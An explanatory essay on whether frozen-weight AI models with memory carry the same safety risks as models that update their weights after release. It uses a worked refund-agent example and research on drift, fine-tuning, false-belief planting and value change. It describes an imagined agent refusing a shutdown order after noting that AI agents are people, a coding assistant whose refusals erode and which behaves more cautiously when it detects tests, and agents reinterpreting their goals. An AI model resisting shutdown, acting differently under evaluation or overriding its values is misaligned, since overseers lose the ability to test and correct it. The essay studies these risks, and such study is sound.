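# Do frozen AI models with memory carry the same risks as models that keep training?

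## How a model can learn after release

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers normally train a model, test it, release it, and then leave the weights alone. Most language models now in service are frozen, meaning that their weights do not change during use.

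A model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. It can pick up a user's preferences halfway through a conversation, and if it keeps notes, it can apply them a month later. Researchers are also working on a more direct kind of learning, online weight updates, which change a model's weights during deployment based on what it encounters there. The safety worry is that developers test a model before release, and if it then keeps training, the model in use is no longer the one they tested. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a magazine article from January 2026, reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos that such training may invalidate earlier safety tests. The worry may also apply to a frozen model with a memory, since it too behaves differently after a month of use than it did in the test.

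### Weights and context

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units joined by connections, and each weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. Training then repeats one operation an enormous number of times. The training program feeds the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicted the next fragment, and calculates for every weight how much a slight increase would raise or lower the error. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a little way in the direction that shrinks the error:

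new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

After this phase, developers usually train the model further on ratings, to push it towards answers people prefer. All of this training happens in big batches before release. According to Transformer, telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights.

What the user types goes into the context instead. The context is all the text that a model receives when it produces an output: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes and documents the surrounding software has added. A context can hold 128,000 tokens (the fragments that models read and write), which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay on the prospects for learning in the weights, equates with a 300-page book. A session is one run of a model with a single context, which the software discards when the session ends. A popular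 model runs as many copies at once, called instances. They all have the same weights, but each has its own context and perhaps its own memory.

As long as its network design stays the same, a released model can learn from experience only through a change in its weights or its context. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write the model's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), where θ stands for the weights and c for the context.

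### A refund agent that learns both ways

Suppose a shop uses a model as a support agent that only decides whether to grant refunds. The model adds up all the factors in favor of a refund into a single score and converts the score into a probability with the logistic function, σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). At release the score consists of one weight, 0.2, so the agent grants a refund with probability σ(0.2) = 0.55.

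One day the model grants a refund and the customer leaves a good rating. If the shop has switched on online weight updates, the training program makes the rated action more likely. The slope of the logarithm of σ(w) with respect to the weight w is 1 − σ(w), which is 0.45 at the current weight of 0.2. The training program moves the weight uphill this time, because the aim is to raise a probability rather than lower an error. One step of size 1 takes the weight from 0.2 to 0.65, which raises the probability of a refund from σ(0.2) = 0.55 to σ(0.65) = 0.66.

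An agent with frozen weights can instead write itself a note that the customer was pleased to get the money back. Suppose reading this note adds 0.45 to the same score. The weight is still 0.2, but the probability rises to σ(0.2 + 0.45) = 0.66, so a customer could not tell this agent from the one whose weight changed.

The shop could undo the note's effect by deleting it, which restores the probability to exactly 0.55. The updated weight has no separate part to delete, so the shop can get back to 0.55 only by loading a saved copy of the old weight. A later bad rating would not fully reverse the update, because the opposite step, taken from the new weight, subtracts only 0.34 and leaves the probability at 0.58. The new weight also affects every instance that loads it, while the note affects only sessions whose context includes it, though sharing one notebook among all the shop's agents removes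 most of that difference.

The example makes both methods look more predictable than they are. A real gradient step changes a great many weights at once and can disrupt behaviour unrelated to refunds, and nobody can predict how much a sentence in a note will add to a score.

### Learning through text

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by its context, without any change to its weights. A model given three invoices in a company's house style will usually lay out the fourth the same way. According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this ability in 2020. The effect ends with the session unless something carries the text into the next one.

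A model can add to its own context by keeping a scratchpad, which is text it writes for itself while working on a task, such as a plan or a list of fixes that failed. Each line goes back into the context and influences the lines after it, so an early mistake can affect the whole job. When a long job outgrows the context, the software replaces the older text with a summary, a step that developers call compaction. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes compaction reducing hours of work to a few thousand tokens. The model loses any details that the summary leaves out.

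Retrieval means searching a store of documents and placing the relevant ones in the model's context. A chatbot that searches the web does this. The store is separate from the model, and people other than the developer may edit it. For example, if a shop edits its returns policy online, a chatbot that retrieves the new version will answer differently even though the model hasn't changed.

Persistent memory consists of notes, files or other stored material that carry over from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, gives an example similar to the refund agent. A user asks for help with a customer-service ticket. The model requests a listing of its memory directory, and the developer's own software returns one that includes a file of service guidelines and a file of refund policies. The model requests the guidelines, receives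 the text in its context, and drafts a reply that follows them. It can also create, edit, rename and delete files in the directory. Developers do not have to prompt the model to use its memory, because the service automatically adds an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else and to record progress there, since the context might be lost at any moment.

Consumer products now write memories in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes this change in ChatGPT. The first version of memory, from April 2024, stored notes during a conversation, typically when the user asked for one. A year later OpenAI added a process that runs between conversations, reads past chats and selects what to keep. The 2026 version relies on that process, and many entries are now saved without anyone asking for them. It also revises old entries, for example by changing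 a line about an upcoming trip to Singapore to say that the trip has happened. Users can read and correct a summary of the result.

Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line, can store procedures as well as facts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other embodied systems, cites Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft. Voyager wrote small programs, checked that they worked, and stored them for later tasks without changing the model's weights. Coding agents do something similar with skills written in plain language. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), the agent revises a written skill after feedback and loads it again for later tasks. When several families of programming problems share one memory, a repair rule learned from one family may end up in the prompts for another, where it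 doesn't belong.

All these methods work through the context, which *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) describes as the only way experience can affect a frozen model's decisions. The paper also describes the loop this creates. What the software retrieves changes what the agent does, which changes the experiences that are stored and therefore what the software retrieves next time.

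Most of this material is text that a person can read. An exception is what the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls activation memory, which consists of the intermediate numbers a model computes while reading. Software can save these numbers and feed them back later without changing the model's weights, but they are hard to inspect and work only with the model that produced them.

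### Learning by changing the weights

An online weight update is the same gradient step as in the refund example, but it happens after release and trains the model on what it has just done. Updating billions of weights takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen base model. The survey of agent memory uses the term parametric memory only for parameters that can still change with experience after deployment, which excludes the knowledge a model gained in its original training.

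Mirtaheri and colleagues compared learning in context with learning through weight updates. They gave a model with 9 billion weights a stream of related tasks in each of four settings, for a total of 109 tasks. These included fixing bugs in one software project and repairing queries to one database. The model could keep its past attempts in the context, train an adapter on them, or do both, and the researchers scored each task before the model had learned anything from it. Without any learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. The best method that used only the context reached 49.4%, and adding weight updates through reinforcement learning (training on rewards) raised that to 51.6%. Most of the gain in this experiment therefore came without changing any weights. However, the experiment used only one fairly small model, and the researchers cite an earlier comparison, on an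 adversarial instruction-following task, in which weight updates did better than in-context learning.

One reason developers hold back from online updates is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities because training on new material overwrites the weights that supported them. Another reason is the risk of abuse. Transformer notes that bad actors could easily make a model racist if every piece of user feedback changed it.

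### Four levels, and a notation for them

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) sorts these mechanisms by where the change happens. It starts from a system that does not learn and distinguishes three levels of continual learning, CL1 to CL3, which a single product can combine.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | In the refund example |
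|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen system | Nothing | No carry-over, even between turns | 0.55 for every customer |
| CL1, in-context | The conversation so far | Until the session ends | A complaint earlier in the chat shifts the odds for that chat |
| CL2, storage-based | Notes, files, documents | Across sessions | The note gives 0.66 wherever the software loads it |
| CL3, parameter-based | Weights or other parameters | Across sessions | The new weight gives 0.66 with no note at all |

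In the table, "frozen" describes a system that carries nothing over, even from one message to the next. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which is only that the model's weights are fixed. A model with fixed weights and a notebook is at CL2. The top level, CL3, includes weight updates and changes to how the parts of an agent fit together. Some retrieval systems that keep updating their search index fall partly under CL3.

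The notation treats all the levels alike. Let s count sessions and t count turns, a turn being one input and the reply to it. Everything the system carries with it at that moment, whether text, stored memories or weights, makes up its state, z_{s,t}. Given an input x, the system draws its output y from a probability distribution that depends on both:

p(y | z_{s,t}, x), or in words, p(output | state, input)

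After the turn an update rule produces a new state from the old state, the input, the output and any feedback r from the environment. With U for the update rule, a turn within a session looks like this:

z_{s,t+1} = U(z_{s,t}, x_{s,t}, y_{s,t}, r_{s,t})

In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value, z_{0,0}, so the output depends only on the input. The refund agent's state is a pair of numbers, the weight and the amount the notes add. It starts at (0.2, 0). The gradient step changes it to (0.65, 0), and the note changes it to (0.2, 0.45). Because p(refund) depends only on the sum of the two numbers, it is 0.66 in both cases.

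The formula treats a change to any part of the state the same way, so it shows that a system with frozen weights can still change its behaviour from turn to turn, and that instances which start out identical will diverge as they meet different users. This is why Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to test the path a system takes as well as its starting point. Drift, a gradual change in behaviour after release that nobody decided on, needs only an update rule and time. But the formula leaves out how easily a person can read the state, how far an update spreads, and whether anyone can reverse it, and notes and weights may differ a good deal in these respects.

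### What is in use in late 2026

The lower levels are already widely used. Every chatbot conversation longer than one message involves CL1. For CL2, OpenAI says it built its memory system to serve hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. Anthropic offers its memory tool on all Claude models from the fourth generation on, and its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announces a public beta of cross-session memory for agents that Anthropic hosts. One customer quoted in the announcement credits the feature with speeding up document verification by 30%.

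Changing a model's weights during use remains mostly a research subject. Pacchiardi and colleagues described it that way in May 2026, and the situation had changed only a little by November 17, when Mirtaheri and colleagues wrote that developers still apply reinforcement learning and related training methods mainly before deployment, although some recent systems also use them on deployed agents. The experiments tend to be small. In *Online Learning for LLMs*, Derehag (2026) updated an adapter on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using six recorded question-and-answer interactions. Other researchers have built networks, also at modest scale, in which a memory module updates its own weights as it processes input.

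### Retraining and fine-tuning

Derehag's experiment also compared online updates with ordinary retraining by running the same update in two ways. In the offline version, a separate trainer read the saved text of each interaction, repeated the model's computation and sent back a new adapter. In the online version, the server that had answered the question kept its intermediate results and applied the update immediately. The online version took about a third less total time, but its peak memory use on the serving machine was 16.06 GiB, compared with 3.04 GiB for the offline version. The resulting adapters were bit-for-bit identical. Since online learning and retraining can't be distinguished by their arithmetic, the important difference for safety is what happens between the gradient step and the next user.

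In periodic retraining, the developer gathers data, trains a new version, tests it and releases it as a replacement. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists the checks that accumulate for a released model file: a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to break it, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. All of these apply to one exact set of weights. Retraining produces a new set, and the developer can repeat the checks before anyone relies on it. With online updates in the strict sense, the model uses the changed weights to answer the next request before anyone has examined them.

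The coding-tool company Cursor uses a method near the border between retraining and online updating. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training a code-suggestion model on which suggestions users accepted and rejected, at a volume of more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes extending a similar approach to Composer, the company's coding agent. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of real use, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and releases the result if it passes automatic tests. Because users only get weights that have passed the tests, this is closer to very fast retraining than to online updating. Still, the training signal comes directly from live use, and a five-hour cycle leaves time only for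 checks that a computer can run quickly.

Customers can also order fine-tuning. A company picks some examples, pays for a short extra round of training, and gets its own variant of the model. Google's Vertex AI platform offers this for its Gemini models, using adapters. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count such one-off training, or new versions from the developer, as continual learning, because in neither case does the model adapt continuously and on its own. A shop that fine-tunes its refund agent on last year's tickets might end up with a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.2, and that weight will then stay the same until somebody orders another round.

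## The view that frozen weights keep the main safety guarantees

Between rounds of training, a model's weights stay as they were when testers examined them. On one view, most of what developers and regulators can promise about a model depends on its weights staying fixed, and giving the model notes or a search tool does not change them. Fazl Barez, a researcher at the University of Oxford, sets out this view in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

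### A fixed object to test

Barez describes current practice as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Without freezing, a test report would not apply to the released product. Suppose a government safety institute tests a developer's model M and reports on what it can do. The developer then releases M, so the report describes the model people use. The same holds with periodic retraining, because each new version gets its own test and report. But if M learns from its users, it soon becomes M′, then M″, and the institute's report describes a model that nobody uses any more.

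Aviation relies on the same idea. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a paper on building a documented argument that a system is safe, contrasts AI systems with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification.

Retesting a model after every update is impractical. Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026) that current evaluations cost too much to run continually, as does the training on ratings that teaches a model how to behave. Barez adds that a model that learns from everything it encounters also learns from the tests, so it may get better at passing them without getting safer.

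Barez treats memory and retrieval as a separate matter because they leave the weights unchanged. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because someone can simply delete a harmful document, as the shop could delete the refund agent's note. Removing a harmful pattern from the weights means finding it among billions of numbers and cutting it out, which Barez compares to brain surgery and says nobody knows how to do reliably. Four months later, however, Barez co-wrote with Pacchiardi and colleagues the paper that counts context and memory as levels of continual learning.

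### CodeBot after six months

Barez gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. If its weights are frozen and its training ended in January, it lacks information about a code library released in March, and it repeats mistakes that users have corrected a hundred times. Suppose its developer therefore lets the weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. Before release, evaluators found that CodeBot refused to write malware, gave only limited help with known software vulnerabilities, and wrote secure code by default. Barez describes three ways these findings could stop being true over the next six months, even without an attacker.

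If security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons and those discussions update its weights, it might become better at breaking into software than the report indicates.

Its refusals might also weaken. Some users object to a refusal by saying they are security professionals who need the code for an authorised test. Many are telling the truth, and they are pleased when CodeBot complies, so a model that learns from user satisfaction learns to comply more often.

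The logistic function from the refund example shows how this could add up. Suppose CodeBot starts with a score of 3 for refusing a certain kind of request, so it refuses with probability σ(3) = 0.95. Each time it gives way, a happy user triggers a training step of size 0.01, while refusals trigger none. Each step lowers the score by 0.01 × σ(score), just under 0.01 at first. After about 400 steps, or roughly 2,600 requests, the score reaches 0 and CodeBot refuses only half the time. The decline starts slowly, because CodeBot at first gives way to only one request in twenty, and speeds up as each concession makes the next more likely. The example uses invented numbers, but it shows that small updates in the same direction can undo a strong refusal without any single step looking alarming.

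Finally, CodeBot might learn to recognise a test. Formal wording and systematic probing are signs of an evaluation, and if CodeBot becomes more cautious when it notices them, it will look safer in tests than it is in use. Freezing the weights only partly protects against this, since ordinary training before release could teach a model the same habit.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and Barez expects it will be some time before the leading models learn this way. The closest product in use is probably Cursor's code-suggestion model. The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend noted in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that Cursor updates this model several times a day.

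### A function that rewrites itself

Samuel Knoche reaches a similar position in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* by asking what it would take to guarantee that a model is safe. A frozen model is a fixed function, and a guarantee for it has this form:

for every input x, the output of π_θ(· | x) is safe

Knoche considers this hard enough already. If the weights also update after each input, the guarantee has to cover every set of weights the model could reach. Writing θₖ for the weights after k updates, it becomes:

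for every history x₁, …, xₖ and every next input x, the output of π_θₖ(· | x) is safe

Suppose a model could receive only 1,000 different inputs. If its weights are frozen, verifying it takes 1,000 checks. If it keeps training, three updates could produce 1,000³, or a billion, different sets of weights, and each would need its own 1,000 checks. Knoche concludes that verification has no clear stopping point, since there is no final update, and that the openings available to an attacker change as people use the model.

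A note in an agent's notebook is part of the input x. It creates no new function to check, so a guarantee that covered every input would also cover every possible notebook. This is perhaps the best reason to treat notes and weight updates differently. But evaluators can test only a sample of inputs, and a sample of short prompts may contain nothing like the notebook of an agent that has been working for a month.

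Knoche also argues that later learning may cause an "ontology shift", moving the boundaries of the internal categories on which refusals depend. Safety training teaches a model to respond in certain ways to what it classifies as deception or harm at the time. A model that then spends months helping security teams might come to classify scanning a stranger's network as routine maintenance. Its training to refuse attacks would still be in place, but it would no longer classify the request as an attack.

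This view depends partly on whether text in the context can cause the same shift. Knoche thinks in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while weight updates could build new ones. If so, a notebook might change which concept the model applies to a request but could not reshape the concepts themselves.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a June 2026 essay that takes up Knoche's concerns, says that safety measures have so far had the "last-mover advantage". Developers do safety training and testing last, and no later training can undo that work as long as the weights stay frozen.

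### Six guarantees

According to these arguments, frozen weights provide six safety guarantees in total. Some concern only the model, meaning the weights and what they compute, while others concern the whole system, which also includes the notes, search tools, filters and the software that connects them.

| Guarantee | For the refund agent | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system tested is the system used | Testers measured a 0.55 chance of a refund, and customers get 0.55 | Whole system |
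| 2. The system is the same for all users over time | The first customer and the thousandth both get 0.55 | Whole system |
| 3. Ending a session removes what was learned | A complaint shifts the odds in one chat only | Whole system |
| 4. Trained refusals and values cannot be overwritten | The weight stays at 0.2 whatever customers do | Model alone |
| 5. What was learned can be read and deleted | The shop can open the notebook and remove a note | Whole system |
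| 6. Knowledge left out of training stays out | An agent that never saw a manual on refund fraud cannot recite one | Model alone |

Freezing gives the strongest assurance about the parts of a system that are frozen. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes robots whose decision-making layer stays fixed while their skills change. That layer's stability "holds by construction" because nothing in the design can alter it. This gives no assurance about the skills.

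The first guarantee justifies relying on tests done before release. Developers can firmly commit to keeping the weights fixed, as Anthropic does in *Model IDs and versioning*. The page states that each model ID refers to a single snapshot, that Anthropic never changes its weights or configuration, and that any updated version gets a new ID. But it also warns that the surrounding infrastructure can change, including the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each word from the model's probabilities, which occasionally alters behaviour slightly. People use the whole system, so unchanged weights secure only part of this guarantee.

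The second guarantee is appealing because, if every instance loads the same weights, a fault that testers find in one copy is present in all of them, and one new version can fix it everywhere. Some laws rely on something like this guarantee. Wilf-Townsend points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules based on the computing power used to train a model, as a rough measure of its abilities. That measure would become less reliable if models gained abilities in use. If each user's copy learned separately, there would also be at least as many models as users. Like the first guarantee, this one covers the whole system only if everything around the weights is also the same for everyone.

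The third guarantee limits how long any damage lasts. A user may spend hours talking a model into something it should not do, but the next session starts without that conversation. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Freezing keeps the session out of the weights, but it does not stop the software from saving the text elsewhere.

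Barez notes that safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, with no separate protection, so a model that can forget an old skill can also forget to refuse. Evidence from fine-tuning supports this. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, studied services that let customers train a model on their own data, and attributed the resulting loss of safety to catastrophic forgetting. Chan cites a finding that fine-tuning even on benign datasets can weaken safety training, and a case in which someone largely removed the assistant training from an OpenAI model by training it on a small collection of web text. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) predicts that continual learning will also let malicious users weaken safety deliberately, by poisoning the data the model learns from.

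The fourth guarantee is that frozen weights rule out all of these routes. It covers only the model itself. Persuasive text in the context might still get around a refusal, but the training behind the refusal would remain intact.

The fifth guarantee arises because a frozen model can't store what it learns in its weights. Almost everything the system learns after release is instead stored in notes and documents, which a person can open, correct or delete. The guarantee therefore concerns the whole system and depends on good records as well as frozen weights. *Context Scaling* (2026) recommends recording where each stored item came from and having separate ways to reverse changes to stored text and changes to weights. After an incident, investigators could then trace a harmful decision to a particular memory, document or update. However, having a delete button doesn't ensure that deletion works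 well in practice.

For the sixth guarantee, developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Most leading labs already do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering is effective against some unwanted abilities and seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

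In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well such gaps last. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data after removing text about biology with possible weapons uses, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Filtered knowledge can evidently stay out through many weight updates, so freezing adds to the protection here but isn't the only source of it.

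The models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the context, for instance through a search tool, so the sixth guarantee covers only the model itself. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that filtering remains useful for current models because they can absorb and combine only a limited amount of new material through their context. A model that kept learning could eventually take in everything its developers had left out, and a malicious user could supply that material one piece at a time to avoid detection.

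## The view that a frozen model with memory is already a learning system

An agent's notes can supply knowledge its model lacks. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that they can also change the values the agent acts on, even if its weights never change. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Alignment means that a system's goals and values match what its developers intended. Herd, who worked in psychology and neuroscience before turning to alignment, thinks a frozen model with a good memory is already a learning system and carries the risks of one.

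### From a note to a changed goal

The argument starts with the claim that companies have good economic reasons to give agents memory. Herd compares an agent without memory to an office worker with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never gets better at the job. Even data entry has typical errors that a worker learns to expect, and a supervisor can prevent many of them with one remark, such as a warning that two fields often get swapped. An agent that forgets also has to spend computing time looking for solutions it has already found, and it may not find them again. In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, because developers still decided what their agents learned. The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude now leave much of that choice to the model.

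The memory then fills up with beliefs, meaning stored statements that the agent acts on. These will mostly be conclusions that affect its later actions, since it has little reason to save others. Usually they help it do its job, like a note about which folder a report belongs in. But an agent could also conclude, and save, that AI agents are a type of person. Herd points out that an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people would then apply those values very differently. People change in this way too, as when a child learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

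Suppose the refund agent also manages the shop's other software, and its instructions tell it to do whatever is best for people overall. It adds up the effects of each action on everyone it counts as a person:

value of an action = sum of its effects on each person

The manager asks the agent to shut down an old chatbot for good. This saves the staff some work, worth +2, and affects no one else the agent counts, so it complies. Over the next few weeks, the agent deals with agents from many other companies and saves a note that AI agents are people too. Then the manager asks it to shut down a second chatbot. The staff still gain 2, but the agent now also counts the chatbot's loss, say −5, so the total is −3 and it refuses.

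The weights θ and the instructions g are the same both times, but the agent complied under π_θ(· | g) and refused under π_θ(· | g, b), where b is the note. Nobody has overwritten the agent's trained values, so the fourth guarantee still holds, but it no longer protects the manager from changes in how the agent acts on those values.

A developer could try to block notes like this one and allow the useful ones, but Herd thinks it would be hard to separate them. For instance, a refund agent needs to learn that some customers lie about damage, but that belief may also change how it treats honest customers.

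There is some experimental evidence that accumulated text changes what models say they believe. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question before and after another task. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Reading alone had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long political texts, and on 10.8% after doing its own research on the topics. In tasks where the choice of a tool implied a position, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed early, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

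All of this text was still in the context when the researchers asked again. The results therefore support the claim that stored text can change a model's behaviour, but they don't show that an agent choosing its own notes would save the passages that caused the change.

### Agents that reconsider their values

An agent might also change its values by reasoning about them. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) describes how an agent can come to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they recast Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's main example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions but conflicts with some of them. How far an agent goes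 depends on how it weighs simplicity against preserving its existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism.

The refund agent might start with separate rules for refunding broken goods, late deliveries and wrong items. So far, every customer who qualified has also complained. The agent decides that the purpose of all three rules is to stop complaints, and writes this down. The new value gives the right answer in every past case, but the agent will now pay a fraudster who complains and ignore a customer who has a broken kettle but doesn't complain.

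An AI that simplifies its values could end up with good ones. Ngo suggests that an AI that valued obedience and human morality might combine them into the goal of doing what a person would have wanted under ideal conditions. But one that valued appearing trustworthy and forming emotional connections might settle on gaining influence over people. Ngo thinks such changes are hard to predict or detect, but also expects AIs to simplify their values less than people do, because large networks have more room for complicated values. Even people mostly simplify their moral values, and rarely feel a need to unify other preferences, such as their tastes in food.

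Ngo was mainly describing changes to the weights, made by training or by a model whose reasoning later shapes its training. Persistent memory lets an agent store information outside its weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an agent with memory can save its conclusions about its goals instead of losing them when the session ends, and that other instances will read them too if they share the memory.

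Saving can make a rare event matter a great deal. Suppose that in any one session an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching some harmful conclusion about its goals. Without memory, this affects about one session in a thousand. If the agent saves the conclusion and keeps acting on it, the chance that it is in force after n sessions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

After 1,000 sessions that comes to 63%. The calculation assumes that nobody finds and deletes the note and that later sessions don't reject it. Herd similarly argues in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) that even if developers train a model to almost never question its highest goals, a single lapse could be enough if the agent remembers it.

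An agent might question its goals because long jobs require it to check whether each subgoal is still worth pursuing. Herd imagines an agent that has finished sorting product reviews and asks itself why it was doing that. The answer is that a user wanted the product evaluated. Usually the agent would then hand over the results, but it might also ask why it follows users' requests.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists four things that could prompt such questions:

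- Goals can conflict. If an honest answer would be unhelpful, the agent has to decide which goal comes first.
- Developers may want reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that the model will examine its core values and genuinely endorse them.
- Some situations are so new that people have no clear preferences for the agent to follow.
- A new picture of the world can change what seems valuable. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that no sharp boundary separates a person's future self from other people, and argued that it is therefore incoherent to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about anyone else's.

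The essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with its prediction. An agent can work out how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and developers may build agents that don't question their instructions. Even if agents question their subgoals, it is less obvious that they will question their highest goals. The introduction to the same series, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), leaves the likelihood of this to further research.

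There is little direct evidence so far. In September 2025 Herd could find no experiment on how extended reasoning about goals affects a model. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) have since tested something close to this in *MicroVerse*. They put 25 agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent had a fixed description of its original values and moral boundaries, and an editable copy. Once an agent had stored enough important memories, the software prompted it to compare the two versions and decide whether to revise the copy.

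The agents made only eight revisions across three short runs. Over nine longer runs they added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." These changes look harmless or even welcome. But many agents died before they had stored enough memories to reflect, which kept the number of revisions down, and the prompt may have encouraged this kind of self-criticism. Ng and colleagues stress that a rewritten description doesn't show that an agent behaves differently.

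### When releases come close together

When a new release replaces a frozen model, it can inherit the old model's notes. HunterJay (2026) argues in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay about ability rather than safety, that this could provide most of the benefits of updating weights during use. Suppose a model has a context of 1 million tokens and needs half of it for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of notes from each, the other half lasts 50 days. By then the developer has released a better model, which compresses the notes and continues adding to them.

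HunterJay then imagines the 50 days shrinking to a day or an hour while the notes become ever denser, and concludes that in the limit this works the same way as continual learning. HunterJay also makes the comparison in reverse. A model that learns through its weights might first collect new lessons in a temporary store. Every hour, the developer would train a copy on those lessons and replace the old model with it. Cursor's five-hour training cycle is already fairly close to this.

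A shorter gap leaves developers less time for safety checks. However long the gap is, the notes outlast the model that wrote them. If the developer tests the new release with an empty notebook, the test doesn't cover the combination of new weights and old notes that existing customers will use.

Some notes may also end up in the weights. A commenter on HunterJay's essay recommends publishing documentation on sites that developers collect training data from, such as GitHub, so that the next generation of models will learn it in training. Deleting the original file would then not remove what the model had learned. Private records are less likely to be used for training. Herd says in the same discussion that businesses can't let developers train on all their internal use, though they might accept it if someone filtered out the sensitive information first.

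Another commenter doubts that notes can replace learning in the weights. Reading the rules of chess in its context won't make a model play like the best human players. If this is right, a series of frozen models with inherited notes would resemble a continual learner more in knowledge and beliefs than in skills, though Herd's argument depends only on the resemblance in beliefs.

### Whether a note can outweigh training

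A model may give up a belief more easily when it comes from a note than when it comes from training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared ways of planting false facts in a model with 70 billion weights, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They either put the fact in a persuasive prompt or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as true. Both methods usually worked in ordinary tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when the researchers told the models to reason from first principles, or had a second model argue with them, the prompted models often dropped the false belief, while the trained ones mostly kept it unless it contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

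This is good news if someone challenges the agent. A manager who asks the refund agent to reconsider its note about AI agents might well talk it out of the idea. But the agent might not be asked during everyday work, where the prompted beliefs did guide the models' actions.

Training can also change how much a model relies on its context. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured how often a small model acted on a false fact from its prompt without mentioning where the fact came from. The ordinary model did so 9% of the time. When it went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. After the model was trained on documents about 10,000 other invented facts, the rate on simple questions rose to 86%, although these beliefs still held up less well under challenge than ones trained in directly. The researchers caused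 this change deliberately, but developers who train agents to make better use of their notes could conceivably push them in the same direction by accident.

Both experiments used false claims of fact, so they are weaker evidence about notes on what the agent should care about. The model's trained character may counteract a note of that kind. Tallam (2026) observes in *Layered Mutability* that the training that shapes a model's behaviour often outweighs such edits today, which is why simple written instructions don't usually override deeply trained safety habits.

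Tallam's own small experiment shows that memory can nevertheless keep a change going. An agent had a self-description that told it to be careful. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the original. A judging model's score for decisiveness had risen from 2.0 to 7.0, and it fell back only to 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

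(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The test used five tasks and one family of models. It was also about a working style, which a model probably gives up more easily than a refusal to cause harm.

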